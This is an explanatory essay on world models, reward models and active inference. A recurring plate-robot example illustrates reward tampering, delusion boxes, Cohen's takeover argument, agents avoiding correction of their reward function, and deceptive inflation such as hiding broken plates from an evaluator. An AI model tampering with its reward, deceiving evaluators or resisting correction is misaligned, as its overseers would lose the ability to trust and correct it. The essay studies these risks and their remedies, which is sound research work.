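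To reduce the number of labels needed, their method selects questions mainly about situations where an ensemble of dynamics models disagrees. In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, 1,600 answers raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent, compared with 93.2 per cent when the questions were about randomly chosen situations. Learning the dynamics from such answers alone took about a million answers to match what the model could learn from 1,000 recorded transitions.

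A program gave all the answers in these experiments, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the model's accuracy rather than how often a planner exploited it. The method also can't correct reward errors, because an outcome that is wrongly rewarded, such as a napkin in the rack, can still be realistic.

### Short horizons

Errors in the dynamics build up as the model predicts further ahead, so many agents imagine only a few steps. In Luo and colleagues' replays of the failed block attempts, the error in the predicted images was 1.74 times as large in the last quarter of a sequence as in the first. *Dream-MPC* (2026), which presents a planning method, reports only small differences between predicted and actual total rewards on a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum. It gives the short horizon and replanning at every step as the probable reasons. This result covers one task, and the model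 may be less accurate on others.

Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, compared different horizons in text-adventure games. They trained a language model to play as well as a copy of itself that could read the record of earlier attempts. The copy generated the training examples, playing partly in a world model that predicted the game's responses. In the game *Detective*, the trained model gained 19 per cent of the copy's advantage from examples with up to 100 imagined decisions, and 68 per cent from examples with two decisions. It gained 87 per cent from single decisions taken from recorded situations, without a world model.

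Single decisions also did better on average than two-decision examples across five games, although two-decision examples did better in one game. The comparison doesn't show how much of the damage came from wrong rewards rather than other false responses.

A planner with a short horizon can miss later rewards. If the plate robot needs 40 steps to carry a plate to the rack but plans only 10 steps ahead, every plan may have a predicted reward of 0. A value function can estimate rewards beyond the horizon, but it is also a learned prediction, and the planner can exploit its errors too.

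A short horizon also doesn't protect the robot from a large error in the reward model. If the robot is already holding the napkin above the rack, even a planner that looks one step ahead will make it let go.

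## Reward as a signal and reward as a fact about the world

The program gives the plate robot a reward of 1 when the scale under its rack gains 300 grams, so it also rewards the robot for pressing on the rack with its gripper. A reward model that predicts 1 for pressing on the rack is therefore correct. If pressing is quicker than fetching a plate, a planner that adds up predicted rewards will choose to press.

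The household cares about whether clean plates are in the rack, which is a fact about the world. The reward model predicts a signal, the number that the program produces. During ordinary work the signal matches the fact, but the robot can change one without changing the other.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses *reward tampering* to mean inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. An agent can either change the reward rule, for instance by lowering the threshold from 300 grams to 1, or falsify the information that the rule receives, as the robot does by pressing on the rack.

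A saucepan that earns the same reward as a plate is a different problem, because the scale works as intended and the designer chose a bad rule. A better rule would exclude saucepans, but it would not prevent tampering on its own, because every rule needs a sensor or a person to supply its input.

### Three cases

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues built a small simulated garden where an agent has to water tomatoes, which dry out over time. The agent receives reward for each tomato that looks watered. One special square changes its observations so that every tomato looks watered, and an agent that maximizes reward will go there and stay. A separate score, which the agent never receives, counts the tomatoes that are actually watered. The difference between signal and fact is clear here because the designers defined both the reward and the score. The example can't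 show how often agents find such shortcuts elsewhere, since the designers deliberately included this one.

The second case was accidental. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using a reward model that learned from people's choices between pairs of video clips. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that people saw the scene from only one viewpoint, and the hand learned to hover in front of the object, where it looked as if it had a grip. The reward model had correctly learned what people would approve. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

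The third case is a thought experiment in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) about a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent write its own observations. Ring and Orseau considered four idealized agents. The one that maximizes reward would use the box to give itself the highest reward, but the one that seeks only knowledge would not, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself.

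An active inference agent combines both motives. Information gain gives it a reason to avoid the box, but once it has little left to learn anywhere, it chooses by predicted reward. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent has less reason to falsify its observations if it also needs them to choose its actions. For example, a robot has less reason to cover its only camera, which it needs to see where it is going, than to press on a scale, which doesn't affect its vision.

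Dharna and colleagues' collection includes a case close to a delusion box, in which agents playing a video game sought out in-game drug-induced hallucinations to feign success.

### Why past rewards do not settle the question

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a capable planner would deliberately look for such shortcuts. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* gives a short version of the argument. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. In the agent's experience, the reward has always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera read.

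The plate robot's data likewise fit both the hypothesis that reward tracks the plates and the hypothesis that reward tracks the reading on the scale. The two hypotheses assign the same probability to each stored reward, so by Bayes' rule the data can't change the odds between them. If the odds were 9 to 1 in favour of the plates at the start, they are still 9 to 1 after ten thousand plates.

Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022) defends the argument's six premises one by one. The first is that a sufficiently advanced agent will form hypotheses about its environment, including where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person. In Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen gives the example of an agent that plays a series of new video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out what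 earns points in the first few rounds of each game.

The second premise is that such an agent understands the benefits and drawbacks of learning and acts accordingly. The third is that it has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that reward tracks the reading. The fourth is that it can test the two hypotheses with little effort, for example by holding a paper with a different number in front of the camera.

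These four premises imply that the agent will run the test. The reward will match the paper, not the box, so the agent will conclude that its reward tracks the reading and will plan to control the reading from then on.

The fifth premise is that an agent with enough available actions can probably achieve something unless there are theoretical reasons it can't. The sixth is that a sufficiently advanced agent will beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible. From all six premises, Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent would take over the world's resources to protect its reading, leaving people without enough energy to survive. A kitchen robot could satisfy only the first four, in which case it would just keep pressing on the rack.

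### What a test is worth

Suppose the robot has 100 steps left and assigns a 10 per cent probability to reward tracking the reading. Honest work earns 0.8 per step on average. Interfering with the scale earns 1 per step if reward tracks the reading and 0 if it tracks the plates. The robot can interfere once and return to honest work if that earns nothing.

During the test, the expected reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, which is 0.7 less than honest work would earn. But the test has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, and the robot can then earn 1 instead of 0.8 in each of the 99 remaining steps. The expected gain from those steps is 0.1 × 0.2 × 99 = 1.98, so the net expected gain from the test is 1.98 − 0.7 = 1.28.

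Interference is attractive only because of the test. A robot that had to choose one course of action for all 100 steps would expect 80 from honest work and 10 from interference.

More generally, with credence p and n further steps, the test lowers expected reward by 0.8 − p and raises it by 0.2 × p × n. The table shows how the net result depends on p and n.

| Credence that reward tracks the reading | Further steps | Cost now | Expected later gain | Net value |
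|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99 | 0.70 | 1.98 | 1.28 |
| 10% | 29 | 0.70 | 0.58 | −0.12 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.70 | 0.18 | −0.52 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.79 | 0.20 | −0.59 |
| 1% | 999 | 0.79 | 2.00 | 1.21 |

With 99 further steps, the test is worthwhile if the credence is above about 3.8 per cent. A much smaller credence is enough over a longer horizon, which is why Cohen's argument concerns agents that plan over the long term.

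The result also depends on what happens after a failed test. If interfering permanently broke the scale, the robot would again be comparing 10 with 80. A 1.6 per cent chance that the household notices the test and switches the robot off for the remaining steps would cancel the gain. Cohen expects a brilliant agent to find tests that give up little reward and attract no attention, but that is an assumption about the agent's abilities and surroundings.

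The agent that Tschantz and colleagues built in 2020 would not run this test for the sake of reward, however long its horizon. Its planner compares fixed sequences of actions, so it can't evaluate a plan to interfere once and then do whatever worked. Over 100 steps, the fixed plan "test once, then work" scores 79.3, below the 80 for "work throughout". Its information gain doesn't favour the test either, because the ensemble doesn't include the reward model. But the agent might press on the rack by chance, or to learn how the rack moves. If it did, its reward model could predict a reward for pressing after the next round of training.

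### Objections to the premises

The third premise fails for some agents, as Cohen acknowledges. For a program that has only ever played chess, "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one that involves a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records the result. Such a program would have no reason to use moves to test the second hypothesis. A kitchen robot has to model cameras, scales and cupboards anyway, so the hypothesis that reward comes from the reading adds little complexity.

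How much weight a neural network would give each hypothesis is an empirical question, which Cohen answers by judgment. Cohen estimates a 25 per cent chance that the third premise fails for at least 35 per cent of very advanced agents, and a 3 per cent chance that it fails for at least 90 per cent. These estimates are meant to err on the side of optimism.

A designer could instead try to teach the agent that interference doesn't count. One of Cohen's interviewers suggested holding paper in front of the camera during training and marking those rewards as wrong. Cohen replied that the mark must also reach the agent through some physical channel, such as a button. The data would then fit the hypothesis that reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. This hypothesis is more complicated than the one without the button, and Cohen allows that an agent might ignore it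 after enough such complications, though nobody has shown how many it would take.

Designers can also build agents that violate the second or fourth premise. With a short horizon, an agent would lose more reward by running the test than it could gain, as the table shows. A pessimistic agent scores each plan by the worst result among its plausible models. It values interference at 0 and honest work at 0.8, so it never runs the test. In Cohen's theoretical design, such an agent asks a human mentor to act when every option looks bad.

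An agent that stops learning about its reward can't benefit from a test. Dreamer 4's reward head, for example, learns from recordings and then stays fixed while the actor trains. This keeps the agent from discovering new ways to tamper, but it could still learn to tamper if the reward head already predicts high rewards for doing so.

### Is reward the optimization target?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes the more basic objection that reward in deep reinforcement learning changes a network by strengthening whatever computations led to the reward. A network that has learned to put plates in a rack may therefore have no representation of reward and no tendency to pursue it. Similarly, people can know that a drug would be intensely rewarding and still refuse it.

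Cohen answers by returning to the video game example. An agent that succeeds at many unfamiliar games has to treat the score as evidence about what it should do, find out what raises the score, and then do that. This amounts to deliberately maximizing reward, whatever the agent's deeper reason. The answer is convincing for agents that must keep learning their task from the reward signal. But it doesn't show that they would count a falsified score as success, since a player can want to win a game without wanting to change the scoreboard.

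Turner's post also includes a remark by Quintin Pope that an AI that did not care about reward might still take control of the reward button to stop anyone from changing its values. Pope regards this as seeking power rather than reward, but the household would lose control of the button in either case.

Part of Turner's objection doesn't apply to an agent that plans on predicted reward. The 2020 agent's code scores each plan by its predicted rewards, so the agent doesn't have to learn to pursue reward during training. Its behavior still depends on what the reward model predicts for situations that weren't in its training data. If the robot has never pressed on the rack, the model might predict a reward of 0 for pressing, and the planner would then pursue plates. Turner's conclusion would hold for that robot, but only until it presses on the rack, receives a reward of 1 and learns from the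 result.

A Dreamer agent is a mixed case. When the agent acts, its actor is a trained network of the kind Turner describes and doesn't calculate rewards. But the actor was trained on predicted rewards in imagined situations, some of which may never have occurred. If the model simulates the robot pressing on the rack and predicts a reward for it, training will strengthen that behaviour before the robot has tried it.

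Cohen makes a similar point about evolution, which has not made people deliberately maximize their number of descendants. Evolution can select only on what has already happened, and sperm banks are too recent to have had much effect. A training program with a world model can test a policy against situations that have not happened yet.

### Scoring the future with today's reward function

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of planner that correspond closely to learned and hand-coded rewards. The first, their standard agent, predicts the rewards it will receive and maximizes the total, as does an agent with an accurate learned reward model. The second predicts future states and scores them with its current reward function, as PETS does with its hand-coded function.

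In their example, an agent on a grid can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. It changes to the correct one if the agent walks past the user. The agent can also step on two squares that switch the reward for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1.

The standard agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. A planner that scores future outcomes with its current reward function gains nothing from switching the rewards. If it also ignores the possibility that this function will change, it doesn't avoid the user, so the user corrects the function and the planner collects diamonds. If it accounts for later changes, it has a reason to prevent them, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

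The guarantee for the planner that ignores later changes requires that the reward function depend only on the state of the world and affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the robot's reward function, for example, the robot might have a reason to change it to win their trust.

A hand-coded reward function over true states removes one way to tamper, because the planner never consults a reward signal. Cohen also argues in an essay that a planner with a known reward function has no reason to alter it. But if a program estimates the states from camera images, the robot can still falsify those images.

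A learned reward model has less protection. The 2020 agent also scores plans with its current model and ignores later retraining, so it has no reason to interfere with the network. But the network has learned to predict the scale's output, so to this planner, pressing on the rack is another event that produces reward.

### Rewarding what the agent infers

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that an agent should value the state of the world that it infers from its observations, and not the observations themselves. Suppose the plate robot gives a 10 per cent chance to a plate being in the rack. The camera shows a plate in the rack 95 per cent of the time if one is there and 5 per cent of the time if not. After an image that shows one, the probability rises to

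0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.68.

Suppose the robot tapes a photograph of a full rack over the lens. The camera will show a plate whether or not one is there, so the probability stays at 0.1. A reward for the image would be 1 with or without the photograph, but a reward equal to the inferred probability would be 0.68 without it and 0.1 with it. Under the second reward, the robot has to move a plate to raise its expected reward.

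The robot needs the observation model to treat an image as evidence and to discount that evidence after interfering with the camera. A preference prior over states, rather than observations, would express the same kind of goal.

Everitt and colleagues identify when this solution works. First, the reward function must read the agent's beliefs correctly. One model might represent 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The same reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour. A planner that takes such changes into account may try to prevent retraining, while one that ignores them has no reason to do so.

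The second condition is that observations must sometimes reveal whether the task is going well. In another of their grids, the agent can add fake diamonds to its view. An agent rewarded for visible diamonds does best by filling its view with fakes and walking to the goal area. But the view is clear at the start, and again whenever the agent adds a fifth fake, which removes them all. Tracking the positions of the real diamonds therefore helps a model predict future observations, and a reward function can use those positions too.

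Cohen objects that this remedy needs a known environment, which would require designers to write a perfect world model by hand. That overstates the requirement, because a learned model would be enough if someone could read the relevant facts from it. But this is hard when the model's states are latent. Someone would have to work out how hundreds of unlabelled numbers represent "plate in the rack" and check that they still represent it the same way after each round of training.

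Dreamer's reward model learns from the reward signal, so it does not implement Hibbard's proposal, even though its input is a latent state that summarizes what the agent has inferred. If the latent state records that a photograph covers the lens, and the program gave a reward when that happened, the model will learn to predict reward when the lens is covered. Hibbard's remedy requires either a reward function that someone has defined over facts or labels that match those facts even during tampering.

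A reward function could also use the whole history of the agent's actions and observations. Everitt and colleagues show that if a fixed policy can reliably do the task, some reward function of this kind avoids input tampering, because it can reward the agent only for following that policy. But a designer who knew the policy could program it directly.

### Reward as evidence about the objective

In the 2020 agent, reward is an observation in the sense that the agent predicts it and prefers high values of it. Reward can also be an observation in the sense that a thermometer reading is one, as evidence about something else. The agent then treats the objective as unknown and uses rewards to learn about it. If u is a possible objective, Bayes' rule gives

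P(u | r, s) ∝ P(r | s, u) × P(u).

Suppose the robot considers two objectives equally likely: the household wants intact plates in the rack, or it wants a bare table. A person presses a reward button 90 per cent of the time when the objective is met and 10 per cent of the time when it isn't. The robot moves the last plate from the table to the floor, and the person presses the button. The probability that the household wants a bare table rises to 0.9. If the robot instead holds the button down itself, the signal is the same whichever objective is correct, so the probability stays at 0.5, and the robot is no closer to meeting either objective.

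*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) develops an agent of this kind and constrains its actions. The agent can predict the reward for an action from its model of the world or from its beliefs about the objective. It may take the action only if the two predictions agree, so the designer doesn't have to list the forbidden actions. Holding down the button fails this test because the world model predicts reward with certainty and the beliefs about the objective do not.

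*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) applies the idea to hand-written reward functions, treating them as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. If the designer worked only with maps of grass and dirt, the function contains no useful information about lava. An agent that takes the function literally may cross lava, whereas a risk-averse agent that is uncertain about what the designer wanted will go around it. Both hand-coded and learned rewards can therefore serve as evidence.

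Everitt and colleagues find that, if their conditions hold, such an agent's only reason to influence the user's feedback is to make it more informative. This incentive is usually welcome, but it could still lead an agent to forcibly interrogate the user.

Obtaining P(r | s, u) is a harder problem. The 2020 agent can learn p(r | s) from experience because it observes both the state and the reward. No agent observes the true objective, so an agent can't learn from its own data how rewards depend on that objective. The designer has to specify that relation, and a mistake could make the agent dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The usual assumption, that people give feedback roughly in line with what they want, does not describe feedback that the agent has tampered with.

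Everitt and colleagues also describe an alternative that doesn't need this relation. The agent predicts which reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and maximizes that function. Manipulating the user then has no effect on the goal. But the agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the harmless policy.

Cohen doubts that treating feedback as evidence removes the original ambiguity. An agent that learns by watching people could conclude that they act to keep their kitchen in order, or that they act to have certain data entered into its computer, since their actions have always had that result too. The second conclusion would give the agent a reason to take over the computer. Cohen concedes that the second conclusion may be less plausible than the corresponding hypothesis about reward.

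### Corrupted reward channels

False rewards can come from tampering, faulty sensors or software bugs. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treats these causes together. In its model, each state has a true reward and an observed reward, which may differ in some states, and the agent receives only the observed one.

Without further assumptions, the robot cannot learn from observed rewards alone which of them are false, however much experience it has. Suppose pressing on the rack and loading a plate both give an observed reward of 1. The reward for pressing could be false in one possible world and the reward for loading in another, yet the robot would receive the same data in both.

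One solution is to get information about a state from another source. If a person looks at photographs of the robot pressing on the rack and gives them a reward of 0, the robot can't change that judgment by pressing harder. ReQueST similarly asks people to rate behaviour that the agent has only imagined. Cohen objects that the rater has to judge a complicated plan from the images it would produce. If a harmful plan produces normal-looking images, the agent will learn to value plans that look good to the rater.

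The other remedy is to optimize less. Suppose 10 of 1,000 states have a false reward of 1, while 200 others have true rewards between 0.9 and 0.99. An agent that maximizes observed reward always ends up in one of the 10 false states. An agent that picks at random from all states with an observed reward of at least 0.9 ends up in a false state 10 times in 210, or 4.8 per cent of the time. The method depends on good states being much more common than false ones. That is a reasonable assumption for occasional sensor faults, but less so for an agent that can create false states at any time.

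### Evaluators who see only part of the scene

When people supply the rewards, the channel can mislead even if it works perfectly and everyone is honest. Suppose the true value of the robot's work is the number of intact plates in the rack minus the number of broken ones, but the evaluator sees only a picture of the rack. In an hour, a careful robot loads 8 plates and breaks none. A hasty robot loads 10, breaks 4 others and sweeps the pieces behind the kettle. The careful robot's work is worth 8 and the hasty robot's 6, but an unsuspecting evaluator will rate them 8 and 10. A planner that uses an accurate model of these ratings will therefore choose the hasty behavior.

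In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this situation for systems that learn from human comparisons. They assume that evaluators form a belief about what happened from what they can see, and judge accordingly. They prove that, under certain conditions, training produces one or both of two failures. In *deceptive inflation*, the system makes its work look better than it is, as the hasty robot does. In *overjustification*, it puts too much effort into making a good impression, like a robot that holds every plate up to the camera for ten seconds before loading it.

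If designers know what the evaluators could see and how they interpreted it, they can account for this when training the reward model. Lang and colleagues show that the feedback then sometimes determines the objective completely, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the choice of plan. In other cases, several objectives fit the feedback equally well, and more feedback of the same kind can't separate them. Lang and Forré (2025) later look for ways to proceed when designers don't know exactly what evaluators believe, in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*.

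Evaluators can also be given a better view, as the depth cues for the simulated hand did with little effort. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* proposes using interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network is computing, so that people can judge an agent's internal reasoning as well as its behaviour. If the hasty robot's planner had predicted that sweeping the pieces behind the kettle would hide them, an evaluator who could read that prediction could lower the reward. Someone would first have to recognize the prediction among the planner's latent states, which is also the main difficulty with Hibbard's proposal.

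## Turning predicted reward into a goal: the preference prior

Even if nobody tampers with the scale and the plate robot predicts every reward correctly, it still needs a goal to choose its actions. The reward model might predict 1 for putting a plate in the rack and 0 for leaving it on the table, and it would predict the same if the household wanted as little reward as possible. In PETS, the planner supplies the goal by searching for the actions with the largest total predicted reward. An active inference agent needs a preference prior, which gives preferred rewards a high probability, and a rule for comparing its predictions with that prior.

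Two priors can both give the highest reward the highest probability and still make the robot behave differently. The numbers below are illustrations, not experimental results.

### A Gaussian centred on the maximum reward

Tschantz and colleagues gave the 2020 agent's prior a variance of 1, the same as its reward predictions have. If the prediction is centred on f and the prior on the environment's maximum reward, m, the extrinsic term is

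½ (m − f)².

This is the cost of a prediction, and the planner looks for plans with a low cost. Because the effects of an action are uncertain, the planner imagines several possible states for the same plan and averages the cost over them. The average is

½ (m − mean of f)² + ½ (variance of f).

The agent therefore pays for falling short of m and also for any spread in the rewards it predicts.

Suppose m is 1 and the robot can lift a plate with a steady grip or a risky one. The steady grip has a predicted reward of 0.6 in every imagined state. The risky grip has a predicted reward of 0.3 in half of them and 1.0 in the other half, so its average is 0.65. The penalty is 0.08 for the steady grip and 0.1225 for the risky one, so the robot chooses the steady grip even though its average predicted reward is lower.

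If the designer sets m to 100 instead, the steady grip costs 4,940.18 and the risky grip 4,935.27, so the robot chooses the risky one. The order changes at m = 1.85. The reason is easier to see if the cost is written as

½ m² − m × (f − f² / 2m).

The first term is the same for every plan, so the ranking depends on f − f²/2m. As m grows, the squared part shrinks towards zero and the robot comes closer to maximizing expected reward.

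The penalty for spread also depends on whether the uncertainty is in the reward model or the transition model. For plates whose hairline cracks the sensors miss, the reward model predicts the average reward, 0.3, which has a cost of 0.245. Suppose other plates have cracks that become visible when the robot lifts them. For these, the transition model predicts an intact plate (reward 1) with probability 0.3 and a cracked plate (reward 0) with probability 0.7, so the average cost is 0.35. Both kinds of plate earn a reward 30 per cent of the time, but the robot will choose the ones whose cracks it can't see because their cost is lower.

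The prior does not distort the ranking of plans if every predicted reward is exactly 0 or 1 and m is 1. The average penalty is then half the probability of failure, so the agent ranks plans by expected reward. Mountain Car and Cup Catch give only rewards of 0 and 1, so in those tasks the prior could distort the ranking only through predictions between 0 and 1.

### Who knows the maximum?

The reward for running in Half Cheetah depends mainly on speed, and the task sets no upper limit on speed. Tschantz and colleagues give no value of m for this task, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to look for one in their released code. The simulated physics must limit the speed somehow, but the obvious way to find that limit is to train an agent to run very well, which is already the aim of the task.

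A guess for m that is too low penalizes the agent for earning more than m. If m is 1, a predicted reward of 3 gets a penalty of 2, while a predicted reward of 0 gets a penalty of only 0.5. A runner that could earn 3 at every step would therefore score better by standing still. A guess that is too high ranks rewards more sensibly, but it makes the agent give much less weight to information.

A Gaussian prior suits some goals, because a quantity can be too high as well as too low. A body temperature of 40°C, for example, is no better than one of 34°C. Tschantz and colleagues count the ability to represent such "non-monotonic reward functions" among the advantages of active inference. But the designers of reinforcement learning tasks usually define the reward so that more is better, and a Gaussian prior over such a reward adds a restriction they did not intend.

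### Priors that always favour more reward

An exponential prior gives a reward r a probability proportional to exp(βr), where β is positive. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) uses this form for preferences over states. The logarithm of the prior is βr plus a constant, so the expected log-preference of a plan is β times its expected reward, plus the same constant for every plan. An extra unit of reward adds β to the log-preference whether it raises the reward from 0 to 1 or from 99 to 100. The designer doesn't need to know the maximum reward, and the prior doesn't penalize a plan for the spread of its rewards.

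When Tschantz and colleagues scored plans by predicted reward in 2019, they in effect used an exponential prior with β equal to 1. If rewards can be arbitrarily large, exp(r) is not a probability distribution, because its integral is infinite. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, dividing exp(r) by about 1.718 makes it a probability distribution. The division lowers every plan's log-preference by the same amount, so the planner can skip it and doesn't need to know the range of rewards.

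A wide Gaussian with a distant mean gives nearly the same ranking. If its mean m and variance are both 100, the log-preference rises by about 1 per unit of reward when reward is near zero. The table compares the costs of the two grips, leaving out constants that don't affect the choice.

| Rule | Steady grip | Risky grip | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, m = 1, variance 1 | 0.08 | 0.1225 | Steady |
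| Gaussian, m = 100, variance 1 | 4,940.18 | 4,935.27 | Risky |
| Gaussian, m = 100, variance 100 | 49.40 | 49.35 | Risky |
| Exponential, β = 1 (direct scoring) | −0.60 | −0.65 | Risky |

Direct scoring seems better for an ordinary reward signal because it doesn't require a maximum and it keeps the designer's ranking. However, it doesn't protect against predictions above the maximum possible reward. If the reward model wrongly predicts 3 in an environment where the maximum is 1, a planner with direct scoring will pursue the error, while one with a Gaussian centred on 1 will avoid it. A designer who knows the maximum could get the same protection by capping predictions there.

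### Matching a distribution or maximizing a preference

The 2020 objective and the expected free energy rank plans identically only because the reward model's variance is fixed. If the model learned its variance, they could disagree. The 2020 agent tries to match the prior, whereas the expected free energy uses the expected log-preference:

G(π) = −E[ log p̃(o) ] − information gain.

A lower G is better. Suppose the prior is a Gaussian with mean m and variance 1. With a precise plan, the robot expects a reward of exactly m, with a variance of 0.01. With a sloppy plan, it expects to miss m by 1, with a variance of 1. For a prediction with mean f and variance v, the KL divergence is

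½ [ v + (m − f)² − 1 − log v ].

This gives 1.81 for the precise plan and 0.5 for the sloppy one, so an agent that matches the prior chooses the sloppy plan. The expected negative log-preference is 0.92 for the precise plan and 1.92 for the sloppy one, so an agent that minimizes expected free energy chooses the precise plan.

The term −log v causes the reversal by penalizing very certain predictions. Millidge and colleagues describe its effect as a second exploratory drive, which leads the agent to states where it is less certain what it will observe. That description is too favorable for rewards. If the scale under one shelf gives erratic readings, the robot learns nothing useful by returning to that shelf, but a matching agent would have a reason to return.

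Matching the prior makes sense when its spread is part of the goal. Suppose the household wants 80 per cent of the plates on the upper shelf and 20 per cent on the lower. A plan that divides the plates this way has a KL divergence of 0 from the prior, while one that puts every plate on the upper shelf has a divergence of 0.22. The expected log-preference is −0.50 for dividing the plates and −0.22 for using only the upper shelf, so an agent that maximises it would put every plate on the upper shelf. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) raises the general question of whether an agent in active inference should match its desired distribution or treat it as a measure of utility. If the distribution should only measure utility, a reward function can replace it.

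A designer can also specify a preferred distribution that no plan could produce. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues give an example with two states and two observations. The agent's preferred observation appears 60 per cent of the time in the first state and 40 per cent in the second. If the designer asks for that observation 80 per cent of the time, the agent would have to be in the first state with a "probability" of 2 and in the second with −1.

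If the observation model can't produce the preferred distribution of rewards, the agent can still plan by choosing whatever comes closest. But the derivations that treat the various formulas for expected free energy as interchangeable require the preferences to be compatible with the observation model. For the 2020 agent, a Gaussian prior centred on the true maximum reward, m, is compatible, because a state with reward m produces exactly that distribution of predicted rewards. A prior centred on 100 is incompatible in an environment where rewards are at most 1.

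### How the prior sets the price of information

The agent adds the extrinsic term to the information gain, and both are in nats, so the prior determines how much reward the agent will give up to learn something. If a Gaussian prior has variance σ², the part of the cost that depends on f is

(m − f)² / 2σ².

With m and σ² both 1, raising a reward from 0 to 1 is worth 0.5 nats. Lifting the wet plate, about which two networks disagreed completely, would gain 0.69 nats of information, so the robot would lift it rather than collect a guaranteed reward of 1 elsewhere. If σ² were 0.25, the reward would be worth 2 nats and the robot would collect it instead. The choice changes when σ² is about 0.72.

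The centre of the prior, m, also affects how the agent weighs information against reward. With m = 100 and variance 1, raising the reward from 0 to 1 increases its log-probability under the prior by 99.5 nats, so the robot would almost never choose information over reward. A designer who moves m far from the predicted rewards to remove the penalty for spread must also widen the prior, or the agent will stop exploring.

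An exponential prior makes the exchange rate explicit. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, multiplies the reward in the exponent by a number λ, which plays the same part as β. Dividing the whole objective by λ leaves

expected reward + (1/λ) × information gain.

With λ = 2, a nat of information is worth half a unit of reward. With a very large λ, the agent pursues only reward. The designer therefore still has to weigh exploration against reward by setting the shape of the prior, even though the result is called a single objective.

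The agent's success in Mountain Car is weak evidence that a variance of 1 was a good choice. If the reward model predicts 0 everywhere until the car first reaches the goal, every 30-step plan has the same extrinsic cost (15 with a variance of 1), so information gain decides between them whatever the width of the prior. The width matters once the agent has found a reward, but its influence fades as data accumulate, because the transition networks come to agree and there is less information to gain. Tschantz and colleagues used one width and left other distributions over reward to future work.

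Free energy does not determine how to weigh reward against information gain either. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge and colleagues extend the free energy that agents minimize when interpreting present observations to future ones. The most direct extension penalizes information gain, so an agent that minimized it would seek its preferred observations while learning as little as possible. Subtracting the information gain from this quantity gives the expected free energy, so they conclude that its exploratory term is there by construction.

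### When active inference maximizes reward

Da Costa and colleagues asked when an agent that minimizes expected free energy takes the same actions as one that maximizes reward. They studied problems with finitely many states, actions and time steps, in which the agent already knows the effects of its actions and the reward for each state. If the agent can also see the state, and its preferences over states are exponential, its objective is to minimize

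−β × expected reward − entropy of the future states,

apart from a constant. The entropy term means that the agent prefers a spread of possible outcomes. Suppose the robot can place a plate in the rack for a certain reward of 1, or roll it across the floor, where it is equally likely to stop in any of four places and earns 0. Placing the plate scores −β and rolling it scores −1.39. If β is 1, the robot rolls the plate. It places the plate in the rack only if β is above 1.39.

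As β grows without limit, the reward outweighs the entropy, and the plan with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. If several plans tie for the highest expected reward, the agent picks the one with the greatest entropy, which Da Costa and colleagues describe as keeping its options open.

That result compares fixed sequences of actions. The best possible agent can do better by choosing each action after seeing where the last one led. Da Costa and colleagues proved that the standard form of active inference matches this agent, in the limit of large β, when it plans one step ahead, but it can do worse when it plans further. In Murphy's two-move problem, the standard agent values going up at 15, as does any planner that fixes both moves in advance, so it goes down for a certain 20.

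A recursive version, called *sophisticated inference*, works backwards from the last decision. It finds the best final move for each state the agent might reach, then uses those results to score the move before. It assigns going up a value of 30 and selects the right action. Da Costa and colleagues proved that, for large β, this version maximizes reward over any finite number of steps, and that their results also hold for problems where the agent has to infer the state.

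The theorems would not cover the 2020 agent, even with an exponential prior and a very large β, because it scores fixed sequences of actions, like the standard version. It also has to learn its rewards and the effects of its actions, which the theorems assume are known. Errors in its reward model could therefore lead it away from the best plan under any prior.

### What the information bonus is worth

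A large β removes the exploration bonus, but Wei's analysis supports keeping it, because adding information gain to the score can make up for some of what a planner loses by fixing its actions in advance.

In Murphy's problem, going up reveals which of two equally likely states the agent is in, an information gain of 0.69 nats. With λ = 0.1, this adds 6.9 to the score for going up, bringing it to 21.9, against 20 for going down. The planner therefore correctly chooses to go up, and it does so for any λ below about 0.14.

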